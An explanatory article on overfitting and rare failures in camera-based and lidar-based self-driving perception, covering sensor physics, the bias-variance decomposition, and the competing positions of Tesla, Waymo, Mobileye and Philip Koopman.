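# Overfitting and Rare Failures in Camera-Based and Lidar-Based Driving Perception

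## How camera and lidar models perceive the road, and what overfitting means

Driving perception is the part of a self-driving car's software that uses sensor data to estimate what is around the car and where. A planner uses that estimate to choose a path and a speed. In current cars, the perception software consists largely of neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers fit those numbers to recorded drives in which people or other software have marked the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The recordings come mostly from cameras and from lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Companies disagree over whether a car needs both.

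One statistical argument in that dispute is that a camera image usually contains far more numbers than a lidar scan, so a network trained on images has more room to fit chance patterns in its training data and will fail when something rare appears on the road. This is usually called overfitting, though people use the word for at least two different things. Judging the argument therefore requires a definition of overfitting, as well as some knowledge of what each sensor records and how a network turns that record into a list of objects.

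### What the two sensors record

A camera measures the light arriving from each direction and stores it on a grid. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, collected street images in 31 European cities with a camera whose grid had 1920 by 1024 pixels, so one colour image comes to about 5.9 million numbers. A camera emits nothing and depends on sunlight, street lamps and headlights. It also loses distance. In the simplest geometric model, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ covers a height in the image of

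$$h = f\,\frac{H}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length of the lens. Double both $H$ and $Z$ and $h$ stays the same. Leaf Jiang, who runs a 3D-vision start-up called NODAR, gives the awkward case in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* (2021): an adult at 50 metres against a child at 25.

The software therefore has to estimate distance some other way. Two cameras mounted well apart allow triangulation, since a near object shifts more between the two views than a far one does. A single moving camera provides similar information across successive frames. A network can also learn to judge distance from cues such as perspective, shading and the usual size of a car. Jiang considers triangulation more dependable because it rests on physics. His company sells it, but the geometry supports his view in scenes where the learned cues are ambiguous.

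Lidar measures the distance directly. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the formula for the common pulsed type:

$$r = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2n}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $\Delta t$ the delay between sending a pulse and receiving its echo, and $n$ the refractive index of air, which is very nearly 1. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back. An echo after 667 nanoseconds means the surface is 100 metres away. The sensor steers the beam in many directions to build a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and an intensity, which indicates how much light came back.

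The strength of the echo falls with the square of the distance. A surface at 200 metres returns a hundredth of the light that the same surface returns at 20, and eye-safety rules stop makers from simply turning up the laser. Fog, rain, snow and dust scatter and absorb part of the rest. Geometry thins the cloud as well. Suppose a lidar fires a pulse every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically. The rear of a car, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 high, then catches about 44 pulses at 50 metres, 11 at 100 metres and 3 at 200. This matters for detection: Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal (2026), in *CLOCs-R*, relay a warning from the developers of SECOND, a well-known lidar detector, that it misses many distant cars with fewer than 10 points on them. Images stay dense at that range, as *DepthFusion* (2025) points out. (The same paper puts lidar at less than one point per object beyond 30 metres,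 which looks far too low for a car.)

Ordinary lidar records no colour, but that is starting to change. In 2026 the manufacturer Ouster announced a lidar that captures colour on the same chip as range (*Introducing the REV8 OS Family*). New Atlas' *The new LiDAR can make robots see the world like humans* describes a rival from the Chinese company Hesai that records reflectivity, velocity and colour for every point. Nearly all the research on lidar perception predates both sensors.

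### From pixels and points to objects

Most detectors produce a list of 3D boxes. Each box has a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), a position, dimensions, a heading, and a score between 0 and 1. The software accepts a detection only if its score passes a threshold. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the predicted boxes with the labelled ones and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

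A typical lidar detector divides the space around the car into small cells called voxels or tall columns called pillars. It condenses the points in each one into a short list of features, combines the features of neighbouring cells through several layers, and predicts boxes around objects. Other detectors process the points directly, without a grid.

A camera detector needs an extra step to place image features in three-dimensional space. Its first layers turn the image into features that respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, but those features are still arranged on the image's flat grid. *A Survey on Occupancy Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. In explicit methods, the network estimates a depth for each part of the image, and the camera's known position and optics then determine where each feature belongs on a map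 of the scene from above, called the bird's-eye view. Implicit methods do not estimate depth explicitly. They start from the cells of the map, and a learned attention mechanism selects the image features relevant to each cell.

Overlapping cameras narrow down the possible depths, as *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles* (2026) explains in its account of road detectors. According to *SARFusion* (2026), the remaining ambiguity mainly affects objects that are distant, partly hidden or have little visible texture.

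Boxes fit cars and people better than fallen trees or oddly shaped trailers. Many systems therefore also predict occupancy by dividing the surroundings into a grid of $X \times Y \times Z$ voxels and marking each one as empty or filled, sometimes with a class. *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that do this from images alone, and Tesla presented a camera-only occupancy network in 2022. Lidar doesn't give a complete occupancy map either. Its pulses stop at the first surface they hit, so the network has to fill in the gaps between points and the far sides of objects.

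Lidar measures range, but a trained network still classifies a cluster of points as a cyclist. Camera and lidar detectors both learn from examples and can overfit.

### Cyclists on the back of a van

A photograph in MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* illustrates the difference between camera and lidar data. It shows a van with pictures of cyclists printed on its rear. Researchers at Cognata, a company that builds driving simulators, found that image-recognition software marked the printed cyclists as real ones.

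A camera model can easily mistake the cyclists printed on the van for real ones, because the print has wheels, helmets and limbs in an arrangement that almost always means a cyclist in ordinary street images. In a lidar scan, a real cyclist ahead of the car is nearly two metres long, so the echoes come from a range of distances, and some pulses pass beside the rider or through the wheels and return from whatever is behind. On the van, every pulse comes back from one flat, upright surface. Ink can change the intensity of an echo but not its timing, so a lidar detector that has learned the shape of cyclists should be able to reject the printed ones.

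Lidar also has weaknesses, according to the same article. It does not detect glass, says Cognata's chief executive, Danny Atsmon, and it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one.

One photograph cannot show how often this happens, but Braun and colleagues come closer to an answer. They labelled posters of people and reflections in shop windows separately from real pedestrians, then categorized the false alarms of their best detector. Depictions and reflections were among the main sources. Their share grew as the researchers raised the score required to accept a detection, because the higher threshold removed other false alarms faster. The detector dates from 2018 and worked on single two-dimensional images, with no estimate of depth. A current system that uses several cameras and successive frames has more information for telling a flat picture from a person, but it still has to have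 learned to use that information.

### Bias and variance

Whether the mistake with the van counts as overfitting depends on the definition. The statistical definition starts from a thought experiment in which we train the same kind of network many times, each time on a different sample of drives from the same source, and examine the predictions. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) brought this analysis into machine learning.

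Let $x$ be an input, such as an image, and $y$ the quantity to predict, such as the distance to a pedestrian. Let $S$ be a training set of fixed size and $h_S(x)$ the prediction of a network trained on it. Write $\bar h(x)$ for the average of $h_S(x)$ over all the training sets one might have drawn, and $\bar y(x)$ for the average truth among all cases that share the input $x$. In the form that Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, give it, the expected squared error is

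$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_S(x)-y\|^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\|y-\bar y(x)\|^2}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\|\bar h(x)-\bar y(x)\|^2}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_S\|h_S(x)-\bar h(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The average on the left is over training sets and test cases. The right-hand side comes from writing $h_S(x)-y$ as the sum of $h_S(x)-\bar h(x)$, $\bar h(x)-\bar y(x)$ and $\bar y(x)-y$, and expanding the square. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean average to zero, and because the training set is drawn independently of the test case.

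Suppose five networks, each trained on a different sample of drives, estimate the distance to a pedestrian who is 30 metres away. Their estimates are 25, 26, 27, 28 and 29 metres. The average is 27, so the bias term is $3^2 = 9$. The estimates have a variance of 2, so the mean squared error is $9 + 2 = 11$. Most of the error is bias, so a method that only made the networks agree more closely would leave most of the error in place.

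The noise term includes error caused by the limits of the sensor. If the adult at 50 metres and the child at 25 produced identical images and were equally common, the best possible prediction would be 37.5 metres, which would be wrong by 12.5 metres every time. Real images contain further cues, such as body proportions and the point where the feet meet the road, so the true error is much smaller. Any ambiguity that remains in the input counts as noise. Neither a better network nor more drives of the same kind can remove it, but measuring the range with a laser can. This is a good reason to use lidar, and it is unrelated to variance.

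Nobody can draw endless training sets, so Neal and colleagues approximated them by resampling one dataset 50 times and training a network on each version. They also tracked a second source of variation, the network's random starting weights, which can change the predictions even when the training set stays the same.

The formula applies only to squared error and a few other measures. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train classifiers splits cleanly in this way, but a plain count of hits and misses does not. Suppose three out of five detectors miss a particular pedestrian, a miss rate of 60%. If all five behaved like the majority, there would be no variance, but the miss rate would be 100%. Disagreement lowers the miss rate when the typical detector is wrong, so high variance is a useful warning sign but does not necessarily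 mean more missed pedestrians.

### From training error to error in use

Everything in the bias-variance formula refers to a single source of data, with training and test cases drawn from the same pool. Cars leave the pool. A second way of splitting the error allows for that, and it works for any measure, including miss rates:

$$E_{\text{use}} = E_{\text{train}} + (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{train}}) + (E_{\text{use}} - E_{\text{new}})$$

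$E_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the training data, $E_{\text{new}}$ is the error on new data from the same source, and $E_{\text{use}}$ is the error in the conditions where the car drives. Sample overfitting is a large $E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{train}}$, which means the network has fitted details of its training examples that do not recur in similar examples. Distributional overfitting is a large $E_{\text{use}} - E_{\text{new}}$, which means the network does well on new data that resemble the training data but badly where conditions differ.

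The drives used to train a detector can differ greatly from the conditions it meets in use. Suppose developers recorded drives only in ordinary light, but one in ten pedestrians the detector encounters in use appears against a low sun.

| Data | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training drives | 100,000 | 1,900 | 1.9% |
| New drives from the same source | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |
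| In use, ordinary light | 9,000 | 180 | 2.0% |
| In use, low sun | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| In use, all | 10,000 | 580 | 5.8% |

The detector's 5.8% error in use consists of 1.9 points of training error, 0.1 points of sample overfitting and 3.8 points of distributional overfitting. The 0.1 points is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.14 points with 200 misses in 10,000, so by the usual test the detector does not overfit. A million more drives in ordinary light could close the 0.1-point gap but would leave the 3.8 points roughly unchanged.

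Those 3.8 points may or may not be variance. Developers could check by training five such detectors, each on a different sample of ordinary-light drives, and testing them all in low sun. If the detectors disagree about which pedestrians are there, much of the error is variance. If all five miss the same people because no sample contained anything like them, the error is bias, and more stable training would not remove it. The claim that images cause rare failures by raising variance therefore holds only if the detectors disagree.

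Part of the gap may also exist because some conditions are harder, not because of how the network learned. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, use "distributional overfitting" in a narrower sense that avoids this problem: the network must get worse at unfamiliar cases as training continues. Working on medical scans, they found that long training kept improving results slightly on familiar data while results on unfamiliar data dropped sharply.

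Another way to separate the difficulty of a condition from a lack of training on it is to train a second network on that condition and see how much better it does. Braun and colleagues did this for day and night, using training sets of matched size. They scored detectors by the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. A detector trained on daytime data scored 14.5% by day and 33.4% at night, a gap of 18.9 points. One trained on nighttime data scored 18.6% at night. So about 15 of the 19 points came from training on the wrong conditions, and about 4 remained even with the right training data. These detectors are old and their training sets were small, so the proportions will differ today, but few comparisons separate the two effects this clearly.

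It also takes some care to distinguish "new data from the same source" from "different conditions". Video frames a second apart are nearly identical, so if engineers split them at random, the same pedestrian lands in both the training and test sets, and they can't detect sample overfitting. Braun and colleagues split their recordings into blocks, cutting only where the car was moving faster than 7 km/h, so that the same person wouldn't appear in both sets.

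A new test set can differ from the original even when researchers carefully collect it the same way. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet's test set by following its original recipe, and the best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain about one point of that drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The pattern of losses did not suggest that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years, since such tuning should have hurt the newest models most, and they lost the least. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) calls this kind of tuning test set overfitting, to distinguish it from the gap between training and test accuracy. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) lists an unlucky sample, a failure to generalize and a shift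 in the data as possible explanations for the same poor test result, so the result alone cannot identify the cause.

### Why a car misses an object

When a car hits something it should have avoided, people often say it "didn't see" the object. That can mean that the sensor never recorded the object, that the perception model interpreted the sensor data incorrectly, or that the planner responded badly to correct output from the perception model.

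Sensors can fail to record objects for physical reasons, and training cannot restore information that the network never received. A camera pointed at the sun may record a patch of solid white, and in the dark an unlit pedestrian may barely show up in the image. A lidar pulse can pass through a window or fade out in fog. Landymore reported for the news site Futurism that a French and German team covered traffic cones with mirrors, and lidar-equipped cars repeatedly failed to recognize the cones as obstacles.

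In a misreading, by contrast, the sensor data contains the evidence, but the software draws the wrong conclusion. In the van photograph, the camera recorded the print accurately, but the software raised a false alarm. A miss can happen the same way. Only misreadings can be overfitting by the perception model, and not all of them are. For example, a detector that misses half-hidden pedestrians in its own training images has a high training error, which is closer to underfitting.

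In a planning failure, the perception system detects objects correctly but the planner makes a mistake. For example, the detector reports a stopped car at the right distance, but the planner wrongly predicts that the car is about to pull away. A learned planner can also overfit, but it overfits to the driving decisions in its training data, and the number of pixels in the image does not explain the mistake.

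Engineers can often tell these causes apart by replaying the drive. If a careful person, or a better model, can find the object in the raw recording, the sensor captured it. If the planner still steers into the object after someone corrects the detector's output by hand, the planner is at fault. Some cases are harder to classify. MIT Technology Review mentions a Tesla that failed to distinguish a truck trailer from a bright sky. Either the sensor or the model could have been at fault, depending on how much contrast the stored pixels contained.

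The replay test works only if the software has a detector's output to correct. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Andrew Miller contrasts Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, with Tesla. Waymo keeps separate networks for perception and planning, so its engineers can check what the perception network passed to the planning network. Tesla uses an end-to-end model, one network trained to go from camera images to driving commands, and Miller holds that nobody can tell why such a system braked. That is probably too strong. Xu and colleagues note that an end-to-end design can include an occupancy map as an intermediate stage, and engineers can inspect that map. But a correct map does not prove that the later layers used it, and whether an error in such a system counts as a misreading or a bad decision depends partly on which stage the engineers inspect.

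## Four views on sensors, data and rare failures

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, shares the worry of Tesla's critics that camera images contain too many numbers to learn from safely, and he puts it first when he lists what makes self-driving difficult. He still thinks cameras are enough, because Tesla can collect the data to overcome the problem. Others disagree with him, each for a different reason. Waymo's executives say that cameras miss information that no amount of learning can recover. Two executives at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of vision chips and driver-assistance software, object mainly to training one undivided network. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that sensors or data will deal with rare events in the foreseeable future.

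### Tesla: cameras and fleet data are enough

Elluswamy made his case at three conferences. He gave *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) at a workshop of the computer-vision conference ICCV in October 2025. He extended the argument in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) at ScaledML early the next year, and gave a talk of the same title at CVPR (2026), another vision conference, in June.

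A Tesla has seven or eight cameras, each producing 5-megapixel images many times a second. The network also needs some memory, for example to track who reached a stop sign first, and Elluswamy assumes that 30 seconds of video is enough. He estimates that this input comes to roughly two billion tokens (the pieces into which a network divides its input), which the network must turn into two numbers, the next steering angle and the next acceleration. He calls this the "curse of dimensionality", an old statistical term for problems that get worse as the number of inputs grows.

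Elluswamy worries about spurious correlation. With so much in view, many things will coincide with braking by chance. He gives the example of shaking branches. Suppose that in a few thousand clips, trees are moving in the wind while the driver slows for a turning car. A network can lower its training error by linking the braking to either the car or the branches, and nothing in those clips favours the car. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature, like the branches here, that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

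Training on clips in which branches shake and nobody brakes would remove the false link, so Elluswamy's remedy is more data of the right kind. He says Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving every day (some 4.4 million hours), which is more than the company could ever store. Most of it is dull highway driving, so Tesla tries to pick out the interesting moments before collecting them. Some of its triggers are explicit rules, and some are small networks that each detect one kind of scene. Others compare the driving model's predictions with what then happened, since scenes it predicted wrongly are probably worth training on. Elluswamy argues that nobody could stage most of these scenes, because they depend on the positions and speeds of many road users at once.

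Elluswamy shows the same clip in all three talks as evidence that this works. A car ahead starts to spin on a highway, hits the barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla begins braking, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reaches the barrier. The other car is then still moving away from the Tesla's path, so a rule about obstacles in the lane would not yet apply. Elluswamy says the network had learned from many such events that a car turning that sharply is about to crash.

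Tesla's network is end-to-end. Elluswamy prefers this to separate perception and planning because a list of detected objects discards detail and uncertainty that the planner might need. His favourite example is a group of chickens at the roadside. Predicting whether they will cross requires detecting how their legs are moving, and no engineer wants to write a detector for that. He adds that human preferences are hard to write as rules. Driving into the oncoming lane is normally bad, but it may be the right way round a deep puddle if the road ahead is visibly empty. Elluswamy concedes that a modular system is easier to debug, but believes that its potential performance is limited. He also says that Tesla's software could drive in China when it was first released there, although its training data had included nothing from China.

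Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest part. A model can do very well in open-loop tests, which compare its predictions with recorded drives, and still drive badly when its own actions affect what it encounters next. A car might also drive safely for a year and then make one error serious enough to stop the programme. Tesla has therefore trained a second network to generate the video that all the cameras would record after any steering or braking action. Engineers run it in a loop with the driving network. They can test new software on an old failure, such as passing too close to a man walking a dog, or alter an ordinary highway clip so that a neighbouring car cuts in.

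When someone at ScaledML asked why cameras alone should be enough, Elluswamy replied that many people in the room had driven there with their own eyes. He said, "It's actually not a sensor problem. It's an AI problem." He argued that camera images already contain the information needed to drive, and that engineers came to rely on other sensors during the DARPA races, the US military's robot-car competitions of the 2000s, only because software was then too weak to extract it. Tesla made a similar argument when it dropped radar in 2021. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company said that a vision-only system, trained on more than 1.5 petabytes of video with radar data and human labels attached, had significantly outperformed the earlier one.

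Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, goes further and says that extra sensors do harm. In an August 2025 post, reproduced in Teslarati's *Elon Musk argues lidar and radar make self driving cars more dangerous*, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He called the problem "sensor contention" and said Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer. Musk was answering Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had asked why anyone would leave out a lidar that now costs $500. Khosrowshahi also had an interest, since Uber's partners use lidar. Musk's post also said that sensor contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers.

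In October 2026, Musk acknowledged that Tesla's robotaxi service was restricted at night because pets are hard to see in the dark (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*).

Tesla has a large commercial interest in relying on cameras. It sells cars to private buyers, so every extra sensor reduces its profit or raises the price, and the cars already on the road supply its training data. Musk said publicly in 2019 that all Teslas then in production had the hardware for full self-driving. He admitted in 2026 that the computer in those cars was inadequate. If cameras also proved inadequate, newer cars would be affected too. Elluswamy is open about the sales motive and told researchers at CVPR, "If you don't have a Tesla, you should definitely buy a Tesla."

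### Waymo: some of the evidence never reaches the camera

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts the point about human eyes. In a talk to young founders at the start-up investor Y Combinator, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he called human drivers a "proof of existence". He thinks cameras are a very reasonable choice for a company that wants to roughly match human performance or build a system that assists a driver. But for cars that drive with nobody at the wheel and are meant to be far safer than people, he said, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

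Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) gives more of the reasoning. Dolgov describes reliability as a ladder of nines, on which a system climbs from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and each step takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A simple formula has this shape. Let $E$ be the effort spent and $p$ the failure rate:

$$p(E) = p_0 + \frac{c}{E}$$

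Here $c$ is a constant, and $p_0$ is the floor, the failure rate that remains with a given set of sensors however hard the engineers work. Take $c = 1$, and compare a system that has $p_0 = 0.00001$ with one that has no floor. At an effort of 1,000, both fail about once in 1,000 cases, and their failure rates differ by only 1%. At an effort of 1,000,000, the system with the floor fails eleven times as often. An early demonstration therefore gives almost no evidence of which system has the floor. Dolgov warns companies against choosing the technology with the fastest early progress and assuming that the trend will continue. According to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Dolgov's company, Waymo, uses a mountaineering term for the same mistake, calling the plan to develop a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one a "false summit".

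Dolgov's floor is mostly the noise term in the bias-variance formula, the error that remains because the input lacks the necessary information. He illustrated it with recordings from Waymo's cars. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image shows almost nothing, while the lidar picks out a pedestrian at the side of the road. Another recording shows people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and a third shows children chasing dogs across an unlit street. Something can also cover the lens. One Waymo caught a tree branch that its wipers could not remove, and drove back to the depot using its other sensors.

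Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software engineering at Waymo, had shown similar material a year earlier, in an August 2025 presentation. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes videos from it. In one, the lidar picked up the movement of people about to jump into the road, which the cameras missed. In another, a woman was preparing to walk around a stopped bus into the robotaxi's path. The car stopped or steered away both times. Dolgov has described how a Waymo used lidar echoes off a pedestrian's feet to detect the person, who was hidden behind a city bus, according to PodRocket's *20 Million Rides and the Road to Full Autonomy* (2026).

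Thirumalai was more cautious than Dolgov at that stage. He described lidar and radar as an additional safety net, and wouldn't say directly whether he considered camera-only cars safe for public roads. He said anyone judging a system has to look at how its makers built, tested and validated it. He would accept the result if another company matched Waymo's safety at Waymo's scale with different sensors.

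A year later, Thirumalai wrote more bluntly in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that several kinds of sensor are indispensable, including cameras, lidar and radar. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. He told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". He added that during training, Waymo had found visibility far better with all the sensors than with one or more removed.

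Dolgov also answers Musk's question about which sensor wins. Waymo passes each kind of sensor data through its own encoder, a network that turns raw readings into features. The system then combines the features into a single estimate of the scene, instead of treating the sensors as backups that vote against each other. According to Dolgov, the software learns how much weight to give each sensor in each situation, so engineers don't have to decide in advance which one wins.

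This view suits Waymo's business. The company runs taxis instead of selling cars to private owners, so it can spread the cost of its sensors over many paid rides. Dolgov says each of the six generations of its hardware has been much cheaper than the last, which makes today's lidar prices a poor guide to future ones. Axios notes that by publishing its lessons, Waymo was in effect raising the standard its competitors have to meet.

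### Mobileye: divide the task and the variance falls

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, computer scientists who are Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, make the most explicitly statistical of the four arguments. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), they treat the design of a self-driving system as a choice between bias and variance. They argue against the pure end-to-end network, and the number of sensors plays little part in their argument.

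An engineered system in their sense first builds a "sensing state", a model of the surroundings that includes every road user's position, the road layout, the drivable paths and any obstacles. A separate planner then decides how to drive. The sensing state introduces some bias because it restricts what the system can learn: the planner can't react to anything the sensing state leaves out. But the system also has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in its training data, and its developers can train each part on a task that needs far less data than the whole. An end-to-end network avoids the bias of the sensing state but has higher variance, which its developers try to reduce with enormous amounts of driving data.

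Suppose an unrestricted network has no bias and a variance of 9, so its expected squared error is 9. A structured system has a bias term of 1 and a variance of 4, so its error is 5. If ten times as much data divides each variance by ten, the errors fall to 0.9 and 1.4, and the unrestricted network now has the lower error. Tesla and Mobileye can therefore both accept the formula, but they disagree about how large the structural bias is and how quickly more data reduces the variance.

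Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think the bias is small. They argue that Waymo's cars already show that an engineered system can describe the world well enough to drive safely. They add that a company can catch some of what the sensing state omits with a subsystem that bypasses it, and that an end-to-end network has its own bias because it has to fit on a computer inside the car. On data, they say that nobody knows the shape of the long tail, and they describe one possible case in which a fleet of a million cars would need about three years to make failures ten times rarer.

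Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use "variance" more loosely than statisticians do, equating it with "generalization error" and applying it to any failure on unseen examples. If detectors trained in ordinary light all missed the same pedestrians against a low sun, that error would be bias in the strict sense, but they would count it as variance. Their claim amounts to saying that structure improves every kind of generalization. This is broader than the formula they borrow, so it needs evidence beyond that formula.

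They do describe a mechanism. A car will encounter an unusual farm vehicle at the roadside far more often than directly ahead. A network that learns only from the driver's steering and braking gets almost no information from the roadside encounters, because the driver doesn't react to them. If the network must also detect and locate every vehicle, it learns from both cases and may already be able to recognize the farm vehicle by the time one is in its lane. So a sensing state can help even inside an end-to-end network, as an extra output during training.

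Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz explain two oddities about Tesla in the same way. The company's cars show the driver a picture of surrounding objects, which a purely end-to-end system would not need. Tesla had also bought about 2,000 lidars from the manufacturer Luminar. They presume that it uses these to produce accurate distance labels for training its camera software. If so, Tesla benefits from measured depth during development, even though its customers' cars carry no lidar.

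Mobileye sells this technology to carmakers, which could instead develop it themselves or buy it elsewhere. It once supplied the vision chips for Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Fortune's *Tesla rivals joust over how to put self-driving cars on the road* (2016) describes the public dispute between Mobileye and Musk over Autopilot's safety, after a Tesla driver died in a collision with a truck. The essay on bias and variance appeared while Tesla was promoting its new end-to-end software.

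### Koopman: there may be too many rare events to learn

Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving vehicles for about 30 years. He questions whether any company can find enough of the dangerous surprises by driving around and fixing what goes wrong, though he doesn't deny that sensors and data help.

His argument depends on how the rare events are distributed. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, asks what a company would gain from a billion miles of testing if its car met an unsafe surprise once in every million miles. Suppose there are $K$ kinds of surprise, each of which turns up at random once in $m$ miles on average. After $T$ test miles, the expected share of kinds that the car has never met is $e^{-T/m}$. If engineers fix every kind they have met, perfectly and without creating new faults, the average distance between the remaining surprises becomes

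$$\frac{m}{K}\,e^{T/m}$$

Koopman gives two cases, which begin with identical safety records.

| | Fewer, commoner kinds | Many rarer kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise ($K$) | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles per encounter with a given kind ($m$) | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share of kinds met in a billion miles | nearly all | about 1% |
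| Miles between surprises after the fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

With the rarer kinds of failure, a billion miles of testing and a perfect repair process improve the car by 1%. Koopman calls this a heavy-tail ceiling. In the abstract he posted for *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he writes that a heavy-tailed distribution of failures could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) list reliance on that cycle among the common mistakes in arguing that a vehicle is safe.

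Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents, even if people meet it every week. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. Combinations of ordinary things also cause trouble. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign. Every training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may lack examples that distinguish these two situations.

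More training may also fail to correct a known fault. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning is partly to blame, because engineers struggle to identify which new examples would correct a bad behavior. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) also warns that each software update or change in the environment may invalidate a fleet's accumulated experience.

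Koopman is less committed on the sensors themselves than either company. In *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, written before Tesla launched its robotaxi service, he says "these tradeoffs aren't really about the Lidar." A company that sells cheap sensors to many customers gets data from an enormous number of miles, but the data from each mile is poorer. It can't label all those miles by hand, so it is drawn towards end-to-end learning, which needs even more data. Like Miller, he thinks engineers cannot tell why such a network stopped the car, for example whether it was for a red light or a missing manhole cover. Koopman expected Tesla to need much more data than its rivals, and said outsiders could not judge whether its fleet was large enough to supply it.

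His own remedy is to design for surprises. The 2018 slides describe a "doer" and a "checker". The doer is the complicated learned software. The checker is simpler, conventional software that intervenes when the vehicle is about to leave a defined set of safe conditions. This works for speed limits and distances from known obstacles, but a checker can't protect a pedestrian whom no sensor or detector has reported. Koopman recognized this gap, and on the slide that pairs each part of the vehicle with a validation method, he entered a row of question marks for machine learning.

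Companies currently fill part of that gap with remote assistants, whom the car contacts when it is unsure. Koopman regards these assistants as essential to safety. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in those situations. The assistant then needs an accurate picture of what is happening and enough time and control to respond, and may still make a mistake. Koopman writes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that even a lower overall rate of harm would be "only the starting point". He also wants companies to investigate an edge case the first time it appears, whether or not it caused harm, and to follow industry safety standards with independent checks, as aviation does.

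Koopman has a commercial interest in the subject, though he does not sell cars. He co-founded Edge Case Research, whose testing tools appear in the 2018 slides, and he has a book to promote on AI safety in robots and vehicles.

### What Tesla and Waymo now have in common

The two companies' software is more similar than their public quarrel suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, published in late 2025, explains that Waymo's cars also run on a large model trained end to end. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data and picks out objects quickly. A second part, based on Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic. A third uses both outputs to choose what the car should do. During training, corrections pass backwards from the driving decision through all three parts. Teslarati's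 *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy describes the same property in Tesla's network.

The phrase "end to end" no longer clearly separates Waymo from Tesla. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that it describes a way of training, which a company can apply to a system made of several parts. Waymo has been moving towards fewer and larger models, and it expects them to improve predictably with more data and computing power, as language models have. Tesla trains its single network to output objects, traffic lights and 3D geometry as well as driving commands. Elluswamy says that the geometry helps the network learn the right correlations, which is close to Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's case for a sensing state. Understanding AI suspects that neither company wants to admit how small the difference is, and that Tesla may be playing down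 the separate parts of its system for marketing.

Both companies also distrust open-loop scores and test with learned simulators in which the surrounding traffic can respond to the car. They treat the long tail of rare situations as the main remaining problem.

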